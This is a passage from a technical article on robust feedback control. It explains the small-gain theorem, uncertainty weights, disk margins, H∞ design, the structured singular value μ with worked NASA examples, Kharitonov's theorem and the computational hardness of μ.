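Fragility can also increase the amount of data needed to learn a controller. For a discrete-time relative of Doyle's plant, Lee and colleagues proved a lower bound on the excess cost of any algorithm that computes a linear controller from recorded data. With enough data for the bound to apply, it is proportional to 1/(Nr^(3/2)), where N is the number of recorded runs and r is both the control penalty and the intensity of the sensor noise. Dividing r by 100 therefore multiplies the data requirement by 1,000, even though the optimal cost approaches a constant. Fictitious noise helps here too, but it keeps the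 controller from reaching the optimum, however much data there is.

In *At least it's an ethos?*, Recht (2026) argues more broadly from Doyle's example that minimizing a cost function secures only the properties the designer has written into the problem, and that real robustness comes from engineering expertise, simulation and pilot programmes. Venkataraman and Seiler's experiment fits the first point, since its original reward included no penalty for sensitivity to gain errors. Recht also calls the LQR margins "a bit of a mathematical illusion", saying the controller becomes exceptionally fragile once it has to estimate the state. This is too general, because LQG controllers can have good margins, as the recovered designs for Doyle's own plant do. Recht accepts that designers can build robustness into the optimization problem itself, but warns of computational and conceptual difficulties.

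## Bounded model error and the small-gain test

Doyle's LQG loop could fail at a gain error of 1% because the design problem did not include errors in the plant model. Robust control includes them by writing the true plant as a nominal model combined with an unknown part, Δ, and bounding the size of the error at each frequency. The designer can then check with a single inequality whether a given controller stabilizes every plant in the family.

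### Writing down the family

The two classical forms are

additive error: G̃ = G + WΔ
multiplicative error: G̃ = G(1 + WΔ),

where G is the nominal model and G̃ the true plant. Δ can be any stable transfer function with ‖Δ‖∞ < 1. The *weight* W is a known transfer function that sets how large the error may be at each frequency. Stoorvogel, Lotfifard and Saberi (2025), in *On MIMO Stability Analysis Methods Applied to Inverter-Based Resources*, describe the two forms as absolute and relative error.

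With multiplicative error, the plant's response at frequency ω can lie anywhere inside a disk centred on G(jω) with radius |W(jω)||G(jω)|. Where |W| is 0.1, the gain may be off by 10% or the phase by almost 6 degrees. Where |W| exceeds 1, the disk contains zero, so the response may have any phase. Δ has to be stable so that every plant in the family has as many unstable poles as the nominal model, and the Nyquist criterion therefore requires the same number of encirclements for each. Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum remark that one can usually relax this assumption, but the proofs become harder.

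Weights normally grow with frequency. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) compares the measured frequency responses of many hard disk drives with a simple design model. On the paper's rescaled frequency axis, the model is accurate up to 2 or 3 radians per second, and beyond that the drives differ from it in both gain and phase. To get a weight from such data, a designer can divide each measured response by the model's response, subtract 1, and choose a W whose magnitude is at least as large as that of every result at each frequency.

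A weight can also come from a known physical effect. Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum consider a delay of unknown length between 0 and 0.1 seconds. A delay τ multiplies the response by e^(−jωτ), so the relative error is e^(−jωτ) − 1. At low frequencies, the size of this error grows in proportion to frequency, and it reaches 2 when the delay inverts the sine wave. The weight W = 0.21s/(0.1s + 1) is larger than the error at every frequency and for every delay in the range.

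### Separating the known part from the unknown part

Take the multiplicative form and cut Δ out of the loop. Let z be the signal that used to enter Δ and w the signal that used to leave it. Then z = Wu, and w adds to the plant's input u. With the reference at zero, the controller produces

u = −KG(u + w), so u = −Tw and z = −WTw.

Everything except Δ combines into one known transfer function, M = −WT. Reconnecting Δ gives a loop with two parts, z = Mw and w = Δz. M is stable whenever K stabilizes the nominal model and W is stable.

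Other ways of writing the error lead to the same two-part loop with a different M. Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum list four.

| True plant | M, apart from its sign |
|---|---|
| G(1 + WΔ) | WT |
| G + WΔ | WKS |
| G/(1 + WΔG) | WGS |
| G/(1 + WΔ) | WS |

The third form suits an oscillator 1/(s² + as + 1) whose damping coefficient a lies between 0.4 and 0.8. The nominal model has a = 0.6, and W = 0.2s accounts for deviations in a of up to 0.2 in either direction.

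### The small-gain theorem

Suppose that M is stable. The loop of M and Δ is stable for every stable Δ with ‖Δ‖∞ < 1 if and only if

‖M‖∞ ≤ 1.

NASA's slides prove both directions for one input and one output.

*If the norm is at most 1, the loop is stable.* This loop has positive feedback, while the Nyquist criterion assumes negative feedback, so the loop transfer function is L = −MΔ. It has no unstable poles, because M and Δ are stable. At every frequency |L| = |M|·|Δ| < 1, so the Nyquist curve stays inside the unit circle and cannot encircle −1, which means the loop is stable. The phases of M and Δ don't matter, because a signal that shrinks on every trip around the loop dies out no matter how much it is delayed.

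*If the norm exceeds 1, some allowed Δ makes the loop unstable.* There is then a frequency ω₀, neither zero nor infinite, at which |M(jω₀)| > 1. Let δ₀ = 1/M(jω₀), a complex number of size less than 1. It remains to find a stable system that has this response at ω₀ and is no larger at any other frequency. A constant gain with a delay will do:

Δ(s) = |δ₀|e^(−sτ).

The delay keeps the magnitude at |δ₀| at all frequencies, and the designer picks τ so that the phase at ω₀ equals that of δ₀. Then L(jω₀) = −M(jω₀)δ₀ = −1. A sine wave of frequency ω₀ returns around the loop with the same amplitude and phase, and the loop has poles at ±jω₀.

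If the bound on Δ is m instead of 1, the condition becomes ‖M‖∞ ≤ 1/m. The stability margin for this kind of error is therefore 1/‖M‖∞. The theorem also holds for plants with several inputs and outputs if Δ may be any stable matrix of transfer functions within the bound. When Δ is known to have a particular structure, the structured singular value μ gives a sharper test.

The first half of the theorem is older and much more general than the second. In *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems*, Zames (1966) proved that the closed loop is bounded if the open-loop gain is less than one, even if its parts are nonlinear or vary with time. In a handbook chapter, Teel, Georgiou and colleagues (2011) credit Zames, V. M. Popov and I. W. Sandberg of Bell Labs with the most notable contributions to this nonlinear theory.

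### A slow controller and a fast one

For multiplicative error, *K stabilizes every plant in the family if and only if it stabilizes G and ‖WT‖∞ ≤ 1.* K must stabilize G because G is the plant with Δ = 0. When it does, M = −WT is stable, so by the theorem K stabilizes the whole family exactly when ‖WT‖∞ ≤ 1.

The second condition requires |T| to be no larger than 1/|W| at every frequency. Wherever the relative error can exceed 100%, |T| must be smaller than 1, so the loop's response must weaken before the model becomes unreliable. On the Nyquist plot, uncertainty turns each point L(jω) into a disk of radius |W(jω)L(jω)|, and the condition keeps −1 outside all these disks.

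NASA applies the test to the motor model G = 5/(s + 2) with the weight

W = (s + 2)/(0.01s + 20).

This allows a model error of 10% at low frequencies, 100% at about 20 rad/s and 500% at 100 rad/s. Both controllers in the example respond to the speed error and its integral, so the motor settles at exactly the requested speed.

| | Slow controller | Fast controller |
|---|---|---|
| K | (4s + 7.59)/(3.32s) | (19.02s + 180.4)/(3.32s) |
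| Bandwidth (rad/s) | 6 | 30 |
| Phase margin | 91° | 76° |
| ‖WT‖∞ | 0.3 | 1.42 |
| Stability margin 1/‖WT‖∞ | 3.3 | 0.70 |

The slow loop would stay stable even if the errors were 3.3 times as large as the weight allows. The fast loop fails the test, although its phase margin of 76 degrees is well above the usual targets and its nominal gain margin is infinite. The peak of |WT| is at 199 radians per second, far above the frequency where engineers measure the phase margin.

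Following the proof, NASA constructs a Δ that destabilizes the fast loop:

Δ(s) = (−0.704s + 0.202)/(s + 0.288).

Its size is 0.70 at every frequency, well inside the allowed range. The corresponding motor responds to a sine wave at 199 radians per second about seven times as strongly as the model predicts, with 88 degrees of additional lag. The nominal loop gain at that frequency is 0.14, so the actual loop gain is about 1, and the additional lag brings the total lag to 180 degrees. The closed loop therefore oscillates indefinitely at that frequency.

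The same weight limits the gain k of the controller u = k(r − y), even though its gain margin is infinite in the nominal model. Over NASA's family, ‖WT‖∞ reaches 1 when k is about 4, and any larger gain makes the loop unstable for some motor in the family.

### When the test is too pessimistic

Engineers often call the small-gain test conservative, meaning that it rejects controllers that would work. Stoorvogel and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred papers on the stability of inverters connected to power grids, and found that some used the small-gain theorem to check one known inverter on one known grid. They show that the test is very conservative in this case, because two known systems can form a stable loop even if the gain around it is large, and calculating the poles determines stability exactly. But if one part can be any system with norm below 1, the test is necessary as well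 as sufficient, so a controller that fails it also fails to stabilize some member of the stated family.

The remaining pessimism comes from the family, which may contain plants that cannot exist. For example, k = 2 stabilizes all the earlier motors dy/dt = −ay + bu, with a between 1 and 3 and b between 4 and 6, but it fails the test when the nominal model is 5/(s + 2). That model has a steady gain of 2.5, whereas the strongest motor (a = 1, b = 6) has a steady gain of 6, so the weight must be at least 1.4 at zero frequency. T is 0.83 there, which makes |WT| at least 1.17. The controller fails because a disk around 2.5 that reaches up to 6 also reaches down to −1, which adds motors that turn backwards to the family.

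A better nominal model fixes this. The model 5/(s + 1.36) has a steady gain of 3.67, halfway between the gains of the weakest and strongest motors. The relative error is then at most 64% at any frequency and |T| is at most 0.88, so ‖WT‖∞ is at most 0.56 and the same controller passes the test for the same motors by a wide margin.

Including impossible plants does not make the test stricter than necessary if the hardest plant to stabilize is a possible one. In an example from Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum, the plant is b/(s − 2), with b anywhere from 0.1 to 10. They take 5.05 as the nominal value of b, which requires a constant weight of 0.98. The resulting disks contain many plants with phase errors that no real b would produce. Yet for a constant controller gain k, the test and the real plants both require k to be about 20 or more, because the hardest plant in the disks to stabilize is the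 one with b = 0.1.

An unknown delay is an intermediate case. For delays up to τ, the weight given earlier becomes 2.1τs/(τs + 1), and the motor loop with k = 2 passes the test up to τ = 0.11 seconds. The loop in fact remains stable up to 0.18 seconds. Most of the gap arises because the simple formula makes the weight about twice as large as necessary at low frequencies. A weight that matched the delay's error exactly would raise the limit to 0.167 seconds. The rest of the gap arises because the disks include changes in gain that a delay cannot cause.

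Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum acknowledge that a better controller may exist for the true, smaller set of plants, but argue that disks make the mathematics manageable and that the resulting theory is "remarkably practical". When the test fails, the proof also supplies a destabilizing Δ that the designer can inspect. In NASA's example, the designer can ask whether a real motor could have a resonance that multiplies its response by seven near 199 radians per second, and can run the Δ in a detailed nonlinear simulation. If such a motor is impossible, the next step is to tighten the weight and test again, since ruling out one bad plant does not rule out others close to it.

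### Disk margins

A designer with no data on the plant's errors can still measure how much general distortion a loop tolerates. A *disk margin* covers simultaneous changes in gain and phase, which the classical margins miss. To find it, the designer multiplies the loop transfer function by a complex number f and determines how far f can move from 1 in any direction before the loop becomes unstable.

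In the symmetric version,

f = (1 + δ/2)/(1 − δ/2), with |δ| < α,

where δ is complex. For α = 2/3, the allowed values of f fill a disk that crosses the real axis at 0.5 and 2, so the gain can halve or double. The disk margin is the largest α for which the loop remains stable.

This is another case of the small-gain theorem. The loop reaches the boundary of stability when 1 + fL = 0. Substituting for f and rearranging gives

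δ · ½(S − T) = 1.

The known part is therefore M = ½(S − T), and the disk margin is 1/‖½(S − T)‖∞. Seiler and colleagues also allow skewed disks, in which the gain can rise by a larger factor than it can fall, or the reverse. One skewed disk has the margin 1/‖T‖∞, which is the bound from the multiplicative test with W = 1. Another has the margin 1/‖S‖∞, which is the shortest distance from the Nyquist curve to −1.

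Their main example is L = 25/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10). This loop stays stable until the gain alone rises by a factor of 3.6 or the phase alone lags by another 29.1 degrees. Its symmetric disk margin is 0.46, which guarantees stability for any gain factor between 0.63 and 1.59, any phase change up to 25.8 degrees, and every combination inside the disk. The factor f = 1.128 − 0.483j lies on the edge of the disk and makes the loop oscillate at 1.94 radians per second. It raises the gain by only 23% while adding 23 degrees of lag.

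Seiler and colleagues consider simultaneous changes in gain and phase especially important when a computer designs the controller. Classical controllers were usually too simple to give a loop good gain and phase margins while its Nyquist curve passed close to −1. An optimizer with many parameters can improve both margins while making the loop more sensitive to simultaneous changes.

A plant's model error may be tiny at one frequency and enormous at another, and a disk margin doesn't reflect this variation. To account for it, a designer can compute the margin at each frequency and compare it with the expected error there. For the hard disk drives, a phase margin of 45 degrees might be enough if the bandwidth stays below 2 or 3 radians per second, but not if the designer raises it further.

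### Designing for the worst case

So far the controller has been given. *H∞ design* searches for a controller that makes a norm such as ‖WT‖∞ small. It began with Zames's *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity* (1981), which treats reducing sensitivity as an optimization problem. LQG needs a statistical model of the disturbance, but Zames pointed out that in many practical problems the designer knows only that the disturbance belongs to some set. In audio equipment, for example, it may be any one of many narrow-band signals between 20 Hz and 20 kHz. The natural aim is then to limit the worst amplification over the set.

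Zames's second reason concerned the plant. The largest gain of two systems in series is at most the product of their largest gains, while the quadratic norm used in LQG has no such bound. The largest gain is therefore much easier to use when a loop contains an unknown system. Zames modelled the uncertain plant as a ball around a nominal one, and showed that uncertainty about the plant reduces how well feedback can reject disturbances. According to *The Legacy of George Zames* (1998), a memorial article by friends and colleagues, Zames believed that systems with imprecise models are best described by their inputs and outputs, because the number of internal state variables depends on the errors in the model.

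Minimizing ‖WT‖∞ alone is pointless if the plant is stable. Setting K = 0 makes T zero, and every motor in the family remains stable because nobody is controlling it. The designer therefore adds a second weight, W₁, that is large at the frequencies where errors must be small, and looks for a controller that keeps

√(|W₁S|² + |WT|²)

below some level γ at all frequencies. In the general problem, the designer lists the external signals (disturbances, sensor noise, commands) and the error signals to keep small, and merges the plant and all the weights into one *generalized plant*. The task is to find a stabilizing K for which the H∞ norm from the external signals to the errors is less than γ.

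Methods from 1984 could solve this problem, but they required solving a series of matrix equations of increasing size and tended to produce very complicated controllers. *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems* (Doyle, Glover and colleagues, 1989) reduced the work to two Riccati equations, the type of matrix equation that also gives the LQR and Kalman filter gains. One equation is for control with the whole state measured, and the other is for estimation. Under mild technical assumptions, a controller that achieves γ exists if and only if both equations have suitable solutions, X and Y, and the largest eigenvalue of XY is less than γ². The solutions then give an explicit controller with as many state variables as the generalized plant, and a formula for all other controllers that achieve γ. To approach the best possible level, a computer lowers γ until one of the conditions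 fails.

Like an LQG controller, the resulting controller has an estimator and a feedback gain, but its estimator includes a term for the worst-case disturbance given the current state. As γ goes to infinity, this term disappears and the controller becomes the LQG controller.

The one-state plant from the LQR example shows how this works. Add a disturbance w, so that dx/dt = x + u + w, and let the error signals be √3·x and u. The controller measures x, so it needs only the first of the two equations, which becomes

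(1 − 1/γ²)k² − 2k − 3 = 0, with u = −kx.

| Required level γ | Gain k | Norm achieved | Delay tolerated (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ (LQR) | 3.0 | 1.73 | 0.44 |
| 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.35 | 0.29 |
| 1.2 | 7.8 | 1.17 | 0.19 |
| 1.05 | 22.9 | 1.05 | 0.07 |

At γ = 1 the equation has no positive solution, and no controller achieves that level. Above γ = 1, reducing γ lowers the worst-case amplification of the disturbance but also reduces the delay the loop can tolerate. H∞ design on its own is therefore no more robust to delay than LQR. It protects against delay only if the designer includes a weight for delay, which would limit the gain.

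The designer has to supply the nominal model, the list of signals and every weight to use the 1989 formulas. In a conference presentation of an autopilot design that year, Kaminer, Khargonekar and Robel called turning the specifications into a standard H∞ problem "the most interesting and difficult step". A solver will return a controller for any weights that satisfy its technical assumptions, even if W is far too small for the real plant. The designer has to use measurements and engineering judgement to decide whether the real plant belongs to the family.

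## Several uncertainties at once

The small-gain test assumes that the designer knows only the size of a single unknown block Δ. A plant with several actuators, sensors or uncertain parameters has a separate error at each of them. The simplest approach is to check these errors one at a time. US military specifications for flight control took this approach, requiring engineers to vary the gain and phase of one feedback path while holding the others at their nominal values. A loop can pass this check in every path and still become unstable when two small errors occur together.

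### The spinning satellite

NASA's *Multi-loop Disk Margins* (2025) shows this with an example that Doyle published in 1978, a simplified model of a spinning satellite with two inputs and two outputs:

dx₁/dt = ax₂ + f₁u₁
dx₂/dt = −ax₁ + f₂u₂
y₁ = x₁ + ax₂
y₂ = −ax₁ + x₂.

Here a = 10, and f₁ and f₂ are the gains of the two actuators, nominally 1. The controller is u₁ = −y₁, u₂ = −y₂. Substituting it into the first two equations gives

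dx₁/dt = −f₁x₁ + 10(1 − f₁)x₂
dx₂/dt = −10(1 − f₂)x₁ − f₂x₂,

so the closed-loop poles are the roots of

s² + (f₁ + f₂)s + f₁f₂ + 100(1 − f₁)(1 − f₂).

If only the first actuator is wrong, f₂ = 1 and the last term vanishes. The polynomial is then (s + 1)(s + f₁), so the loop is stable for every positive f₁. The same holds for the second actuator. Each loop on its own has an infinite gain margin and a phase margin of 90 degrees.

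With f₁ = 0.9 and f₂ = 1.1, the constant term is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which puts a pole at about 0.005 and makes the loop unstable. For errors of +δ and −δ, the constant term is 1 − 101δ², so the loop is stable only for δ below 9.95%. Equal errors in both channels do not destabilize the loop, because (1 + δ)² + 100δ² is always positive. Testing one channel at a time misses the problem because it keeps f₁ or f₂ at exactly 1, so the product that causes the instability, (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂), is zero.

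A *multi-loop disk margin* allows the gain and phase of every channel to vary at once, each within its own disk and independently of the others. For the satellite it is 0.0997, which corresponds to gains between 0.905 and 1.105, although either channel alone has a disk margin of 2, the maximum on this scale. NASA's rule of thumb is that a system should tolerate having the gains of all its inputs halved or doubled at the same time, but NASA adds that large systems often cannot achieve this because the margin tends to shrink as the number of channels grows.

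Less extreme cases are common in cascaded control, where an outer loop sends commands to a faster inner loop. In NASA's example, the inner loop has a bandwidth of 30 radians per second and the outer loop 5. The disk margins are 1.23 and 1.25 for errors at one point at a time, and 0.84 for errors at both points at once. When the outer loop's bandwidth is raised to 15 radians per second, the separate margins fall to 0.80 and 0.61, and the combined margin falls to 0.37.

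### Errors that cross between channels

The satellite fails when each actuator has its own error. Other loops tolerate any such errors but fail if one channel leaks into another. NASA's *Robustness Analysis Examples Using the Structured Singular Value (μ)* (2025) gives a plant with a strong crossfeed from its second input to its first output:

dy₁/dt = v₁ + 10v₂
dy₂/dt = v₂.

The controller is again u = −y. If v₁ = f₁u₁ and v₂ = f₂u₂, the closed-loop poles are −f₁ and −f₂, so the loop is stable for every combination of positive gains. The multi-loop disk margin is 2 (NASA's software returns 1.9959).

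Suppose instead that both gains are correct but a fraction ε of the first command also reaches the second input, so that v₂ = u₂ + εu₁. The poles are then the roots of

s² + (2 + 10ε)s + 1.

At ε = −0.2 the closed-loop poles lie at ±j and the loop oscillates indefinitely. The leak is small, but the crossfeed amplifies it tenfold and returns it to the first output. If the error can be any 2-by-2 matrix, the smallest error that destabilizes the loop has size 0.196 and acts mainly through the same leak.

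Whether this loop is robust therefore depends on whether such a leak can occur. NASA leaves that judgment to the engineer, who might know, for example, that the two actuators have separate wiring and power supplies. Such knowledge gives Δ a *structure*. Packard and Doyle point out that the structure arises even if engineers know only the size of each component's error. When engineers collect the unknown parts of several components into one large Δ, each part acts only on its own component's signals, so Δ has blocks along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

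### The structured singular value

The structured singular value μ measures robustness for a given block structure. Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, define it for a matrix M, which here is the frequency response of the known part of the loop at one frequency. The loop z = Mw, w = Δz can sustain a signal with no outside input if and only if det(I − MΔ) = 0. The definition is

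μ(M) = 1 / min{σ̄(Δ) : Δ has the given structure and det(I − MΔ) = 0},

where σ̄ is the largest singular value. If no Δ with the structure makes the determinant zero, μ(M) = 0. A large μ means that a small error is enough to destabilize the loop. If M is stable, the loop is stable for every Δ of the given structure with ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ 1 exactly when μ(M(jω)) is below 1 at all frequencies. The stability margin is 1 divided by the peak of μ.

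Two extreme structures give familiar quantities. If Δ multiplies every channel by the same complex number δ, the determinant is zero when 1/δ is an eigenvalue of M. The smallest such δ has size 1/ρ(M), where the *spectral radius* ρ(M) is the size of the largest eigenvalue, so μ = ρ. If Δ can be any complex matrix, μ is the largest singular value, as in the small-gain theorem. Every other structure built from complex blocks lies between the two. Since allowing more kinds of error can only make the smallest dangerous one smaller,

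ρ(M) ≤ μ(M) ≤ σ̄(M).

These two limits can be very far apart. *Structured Uncertainties* (Recht, 2026) gives a matrix whose eigenvalues are ½ and whose largest singular value is about 250. The loop tolerates a common error in all channels up to size 2, but an arbitrary matrix error only up to 0.004. One matrix with these properties has rows (½, 250) and (0, ½). With this matrix, the loop also tolerates independent errors in the two channels up to size 2, and the tolerance falls to 0.004 only if the error can carry signal from the first channel to the second.

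For the satellite, the choice of error structure makes no difference as long as the errors are complex. Up to sign, M has rows (1, 10) and (−10, 1) at zero frequency, so both limits equal √101, or about 10.05. The margin for arbitrary matrix errors is 0.0995, as NASA computed. Two gain errors of that size and opposite sign also destabilize the loop.

### Upper and lower bounds

The minimum in the definition is hard to compute directly, so software brackets μ between two bounds.

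The upper bound uses *D-scaling*. Take a matrix D that commutes with every allowed Δ, meaning DΔ = ΔD. Then

det(I − MΔ) = det(I − DMD⁻¹Δ),

so M and DMD⁻¹ have the same μ. Their largest singular values can differ, however, and each is an upper bound on μ. The best upper bound is the smallest value of σ̄(DMD⁻¹) over all such D.

When Δ has one separate error per channel, D is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers, and choosing D amounts to choosing the units for each channel. A 10% gain error is 10% in any units, but the size of a signal passing between channels depends on the units. In the crossfeed example at 1 radian per second, M has two diagonal entries of size 0.71 and an off-diagonal entry of size 5, and its largest singular value is 5.1. Rescaling the second channel by a factor of 10 reduces the off-diagonal entry to 0.5 and the largest singular value to 1.0. With a factor of 100,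 the largest singular value is 0.73, and it approaches the true μ of 0.71 as the factor grows. If leaks between channels are possible, D no longer commutes with every Δ, so this rescaling is not allowed.

Packard and Doyle show that σ̄(D^½MD^(−½)) is below a level β exactly when all eigenvalues of M*DM − β²D are negative, where M* is the conjugate transpose of M. This expression is linear in D, so the set of suitable D is convex, and a computer can find the best one without getting stuck at a local optimum.

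The lower bound comes from a search for a small destabilizing Δ. *A power method for the structured singular value* (Packard, Fan and Doyle, 1988) presents an iteration for this search that resembles the standard way of finding a matrix's largest eigenvalue. The iteration can stop at a local optimum or fail to converge, but if it converges, it produces an actual perturbation that the engineer can examine.

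The loop is robustly stable if the upper bound on μ is below 1 at every frequency. If the lower bound exceeds 1 at any frequency, some allowed Δ destabilizes the loop. Otherwise, the question remains open. The best upper bound always equals μ for up to three full complex blocks, but for four or more, Packard and colleagues report a gap for some matrices. Helmersson, in *Robust Multivariable Control*, puts the typical gap at 15%.

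### A notch filter and a resonance

Structure matters for uncertain parameters too, including in a loop with only one input and one output. NASA considers a plant with a lightly damped resonance, such as a flexible structure might have:

G = (0.5/s) · ωₙ²/(s² + 2ζωₙs + ωₙ²), with ωₙ = 13 rad/s and ζ = 0.01.

At 13 radians per second the resonance multiplies the response by 50. To counter this, one controller reduces its gain at high frequencies (*roll-off*). The other uses a *notch filter*, which suppresses a narrow band around 13 radians per second and cancels the resonance in the nominal model. NASA lets ωₙ and ζ each vary by 20%.

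| | Roll-off | Notch |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth (rad/s) | 1 | 2 |
| Phase margin | 55° | 65° |
| Gain margin | 5.54 | 2.31 |
| Stability margin, relative to the 20% errors | 3.17 | 0.19 |
| Parameter error tolerated | about 63% | 3.7% |

The notch controller has the better phase margin and is twice as fast, but a parameter error of 3.7% destabilizes it. In the worst case NASA found, the resonance moves from 13 to 12.5 radians per second. It then lies partly outside the notch, and the loop oscillates at 12.2 radians per second. The roll-off controller depends less on the exact resonance frequency because it keeps the nominal loop gain at the resonance at about 0.47, too low to cause instability whatever the phase.

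The gain margins rank the two controllers correctly but give little indication of how much their tolerance to parameter errors differs. The margins differ by a factor of 2.4 and the tolerances by a factor of seventeen, and the margin of 2.31 is within the usual target range. A shift in ωₙ changes the response drastically near the resonance and very little elsewhere, and neither classical margin covers such a change. The controllers also differ in bandwidth, so the example doesn't show how a notch would perform at the lower bandwidth.

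### Robust performance as robust stability

*Robust performance* requires every plant in the family to meet a performance bound, usually a limit on the H∞ norm of the transfer function from an external signal to an error.

Because the small-gain theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition, this limit is equivalent to a stability condition. The designer connects the error back to the external signal through a fictitious block Δₚ of norm at most 1. The resulting loop is stable for every actual Δ and every Δₚ exactly when μ, computed for the structure with Δ and Δₚ on the diagonal, is below 1 at all frequencies. Packard and Doyle derive this from the main loop theorem. The theorem applies to any property that a μ test can express, and the robust version of that property is then a μ test with more blocks.

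For one input and one output, the result is short enough to derive by hand. With multiplicative error, the sensitivity of the actual loop is S/(1 + WΔT), whose largest possible size is |S|/(1 − |WT|). If the specification is that W₁ times the sensitivity must stay below 1, the condition at each frequency is

|W₁S| + |WT| < 1.

For the earlier motor with k = 2 and a relative model error of up to 20%, S is 1/6 and T is 5/6 at zero frequency. If the customer accepts a steady error of at most 19%, W₁ is 1/0.19. The nominal motor then meets the specification because |W₁S| is 0.88, and every motor is stable because |WT| is 0.17. But the two values add up to 1.04, and the weakest motor has a steady error of 20%.

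NASA's last example uses the satellite's equations again, with a different controller. The model allows errors of 10% in the parameter a, along with errors in the two inputs of 10% and 20% at low frequencies and much more at high ones. This loop is stable for up to 2.21 times the modelled uncertainty. The satellite's failure at 10% with the controller u = −y can therefore be avoided by choosing a different controller. However, performance degrades before the loop becomes unstable. The peak gain from reference to error is 1.13 for the nominal plant but reaches 2.16 for some plants within the modelled uncertainty.

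Engineers commonly use *DK iteration* to design controllers for robust performance. NASA's *Robust Synthesis With DK Iteration* (2025) describes it as alternating between finding the best D for a fixed controller and finding the best controller for a fixed D. Packard and Doyle wrote in 1993 that nobody had found a convex method for minimizing the upper bound over controllers.

### Uncertain coefficients and Kharitonov's theorem

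Some parametric problems have an exact answer that requires no μ software. Suppose that the characteristic polynomial of a loop is

a₀ + a₁s + a₂s² + … + aₙsⁿ,

and that each coefficient can take any value between its own lower and upper limit, independently of the others, with aₙ never zero. *Kharitonov's theorem* states that every polynomial in this family is stable if and only if four particular ones are. Starting from a₀, their coefficients follow the patterns

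low, low, high, high
high, high, low, low
low, high, high, low
high, low, low, high,

and each pattern repeats for higher powers.

The proof considers the polynomials at s = jω, where the even coefficients determine the real part and the odd ones determine the imaginary part. At each ω, the family's values therefore fill a rectangle with horizontal and vertical sides, whose corners are the values of the four special polynomials. Some member can become unstable only if the rectangle reaches zero at some frequency. If the four special polynomials are stable, each corner turns counterclockwise around zero as ω rises. If a horizontal side touched zero, its right end would be moving up and its left end down, so the side would tilt. This is impossible because the side always stays horizontal. The same argument rules out the vertical sides.

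For an example, let the motor family with a between 1 and 3 and b between 4 and 6 control the angle of a shaft instead of its speed. The controller adds the angle error to c times the integral of the error, and the characteristic polynomial is

s³ + as² + bs + bc.

A cubic s³ + a₂s² + a₁s + a₀ is stable when all its coefficients are positive and a₂a₁ exceeds a₀. Here a₀ lies between 2 and 3 when c = 0.5, and between 3.2 and 4.8 when c = 0.8.

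| Pattern from a₀ to a₂ | a₂a₁ | a₀ for c = 0.5 | a₀ for c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low, high | 12 | 2 | 3.2 |
| high, high, low | 6 | 3 | 4.8 |
| low, high, high | 18 | 2 | 3.2 |
| high, low, low | 4 | 3 | 4.8 |

For c = 0.5 all four polynomials are stable, so the loop is stable for every motor in the family. For c = 0.8 the last one, s³ + s² + 4s + 4.8, is unstable. The loop is still stable for every motor, because the condition ab > bc reduces to a > c, and a is never below 1. No motor produces the unstable polynomial, because b would have to be 4 in one coefficient and 6 in another.

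When coefficients share a parameter, the four polynomials still give a sufficient condition for stability, but no longer a necessary one. Coefficients usually do share parameters, because a physical quantity such as a mass or a resistance tends to appear in several of them. In the motor example, the coefficients depend linearly on a and b. Young and Doyle, in *Properties of the mixed μ problem and its bounds*, relate Kharitonov-type problems to the case where M has rank one, and show that μ can then be found exactly. The satellite's polynomial falls outside this case because it contains the product f₁f₂.

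Physical parameters are also real numbers, and treating them as complex can be very pessimistic. If the satellite's two actuators share a single gain error δ, the constant term of the polynomial is 1 + 2δ + 101δ². This is positive for every real δ, so the loop tolerates any increase in the common gain. If δ can be complex, the term is zero at two values of magnitude 0.0995. These values shift the phase of both channels equally, by 5.7 degrees, which a pure gain error cannot do. A version of μ for *mixed* uncertainty therefore keeps real parameters real and allows complex blocks for unmodelled dynamics.

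### How hard the exact answer is

Restricting the parameters to real values makes the family more accurate but the computation harder. Braatz, Young and colleagues proved in *Computational Complexity of μ Calculation* that deciding whether μ is below a given level is NP-hard if some or all of the uncertainties are real. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would yield one for the travelling salesman problem and many others for which none is known. They concluded that exact methods are probably futile for general problems that aren't small.

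In *The Real Structured Singular Value is Hardly Approximable*, Fu also ruled out an approximation with guaranteed accuracy, which would have been almost as useful as the exact value. Fu started from the standard hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses with three variables each. Each variable becomes a real parameter, and a polynomial in these parameters is zero only if all of them are 0 or 1 and satisfy every clause. Fu constructed a matrix M for which det(I − ΔM) equals this polynomial. If no assignment works, no Δ of any size makes the determinant zero, so μ is 0; otherwise μ is positive.

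Deciding whether real μ is zero is therefore NP-hard. If a fast algorithm could compute an upper bound guaranteed to be at most a million times μ, the bound would be zero exactly when μ is zero, so the algorithm would solve this NP-hard problem. Unless P = NP, no such algorithm exists for this or any other factor, even one that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Fu and Dasgupta found in *Computational Complexity of Real Structured Singular Value in ℓp Setting* that the problem remains NP-hard when other norms bound the parameters.

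Complex μ is easier to approximate, although deciding whether it is below 1 is also NP-hard. Fu notes that D-scaling runs in polynomial time and overestimates μ by at most a factor proportional to the size of the matrix.

These results concern worst-case matrices, and Fu warns that they are not a reason to stop looking for efficient algorithms. In NASA's examples, the upper and lower bounds on the margin differ by less than 1%, including for the resonance with its two real parameters. The amount of computation also depends on how an engineer writes the model. NASA's first version of the resonant plant contained five copies of ωₙ, and an automatic simplification reduced them to three, so the analysis needed less computation.

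Newer algorithms also cover structures that older software could not represent. In models of fluid flow, for example, the same unknown block can appear several times. Earlier studies replaced the copies with independent blocks, which enlarges the family and makes the bounds conservative. *Structured Singular Value of a Repeated Complex Full-Block Uncertainty* (Mushtaq, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) keeps the copies identical. Its algorithm computes the lower bound by power iteration, then improves the upper bound until the two are within a chosen ratio, such as 5%. In a model of flow between two moving plates, this gave tighter bounds than independent blocks did.

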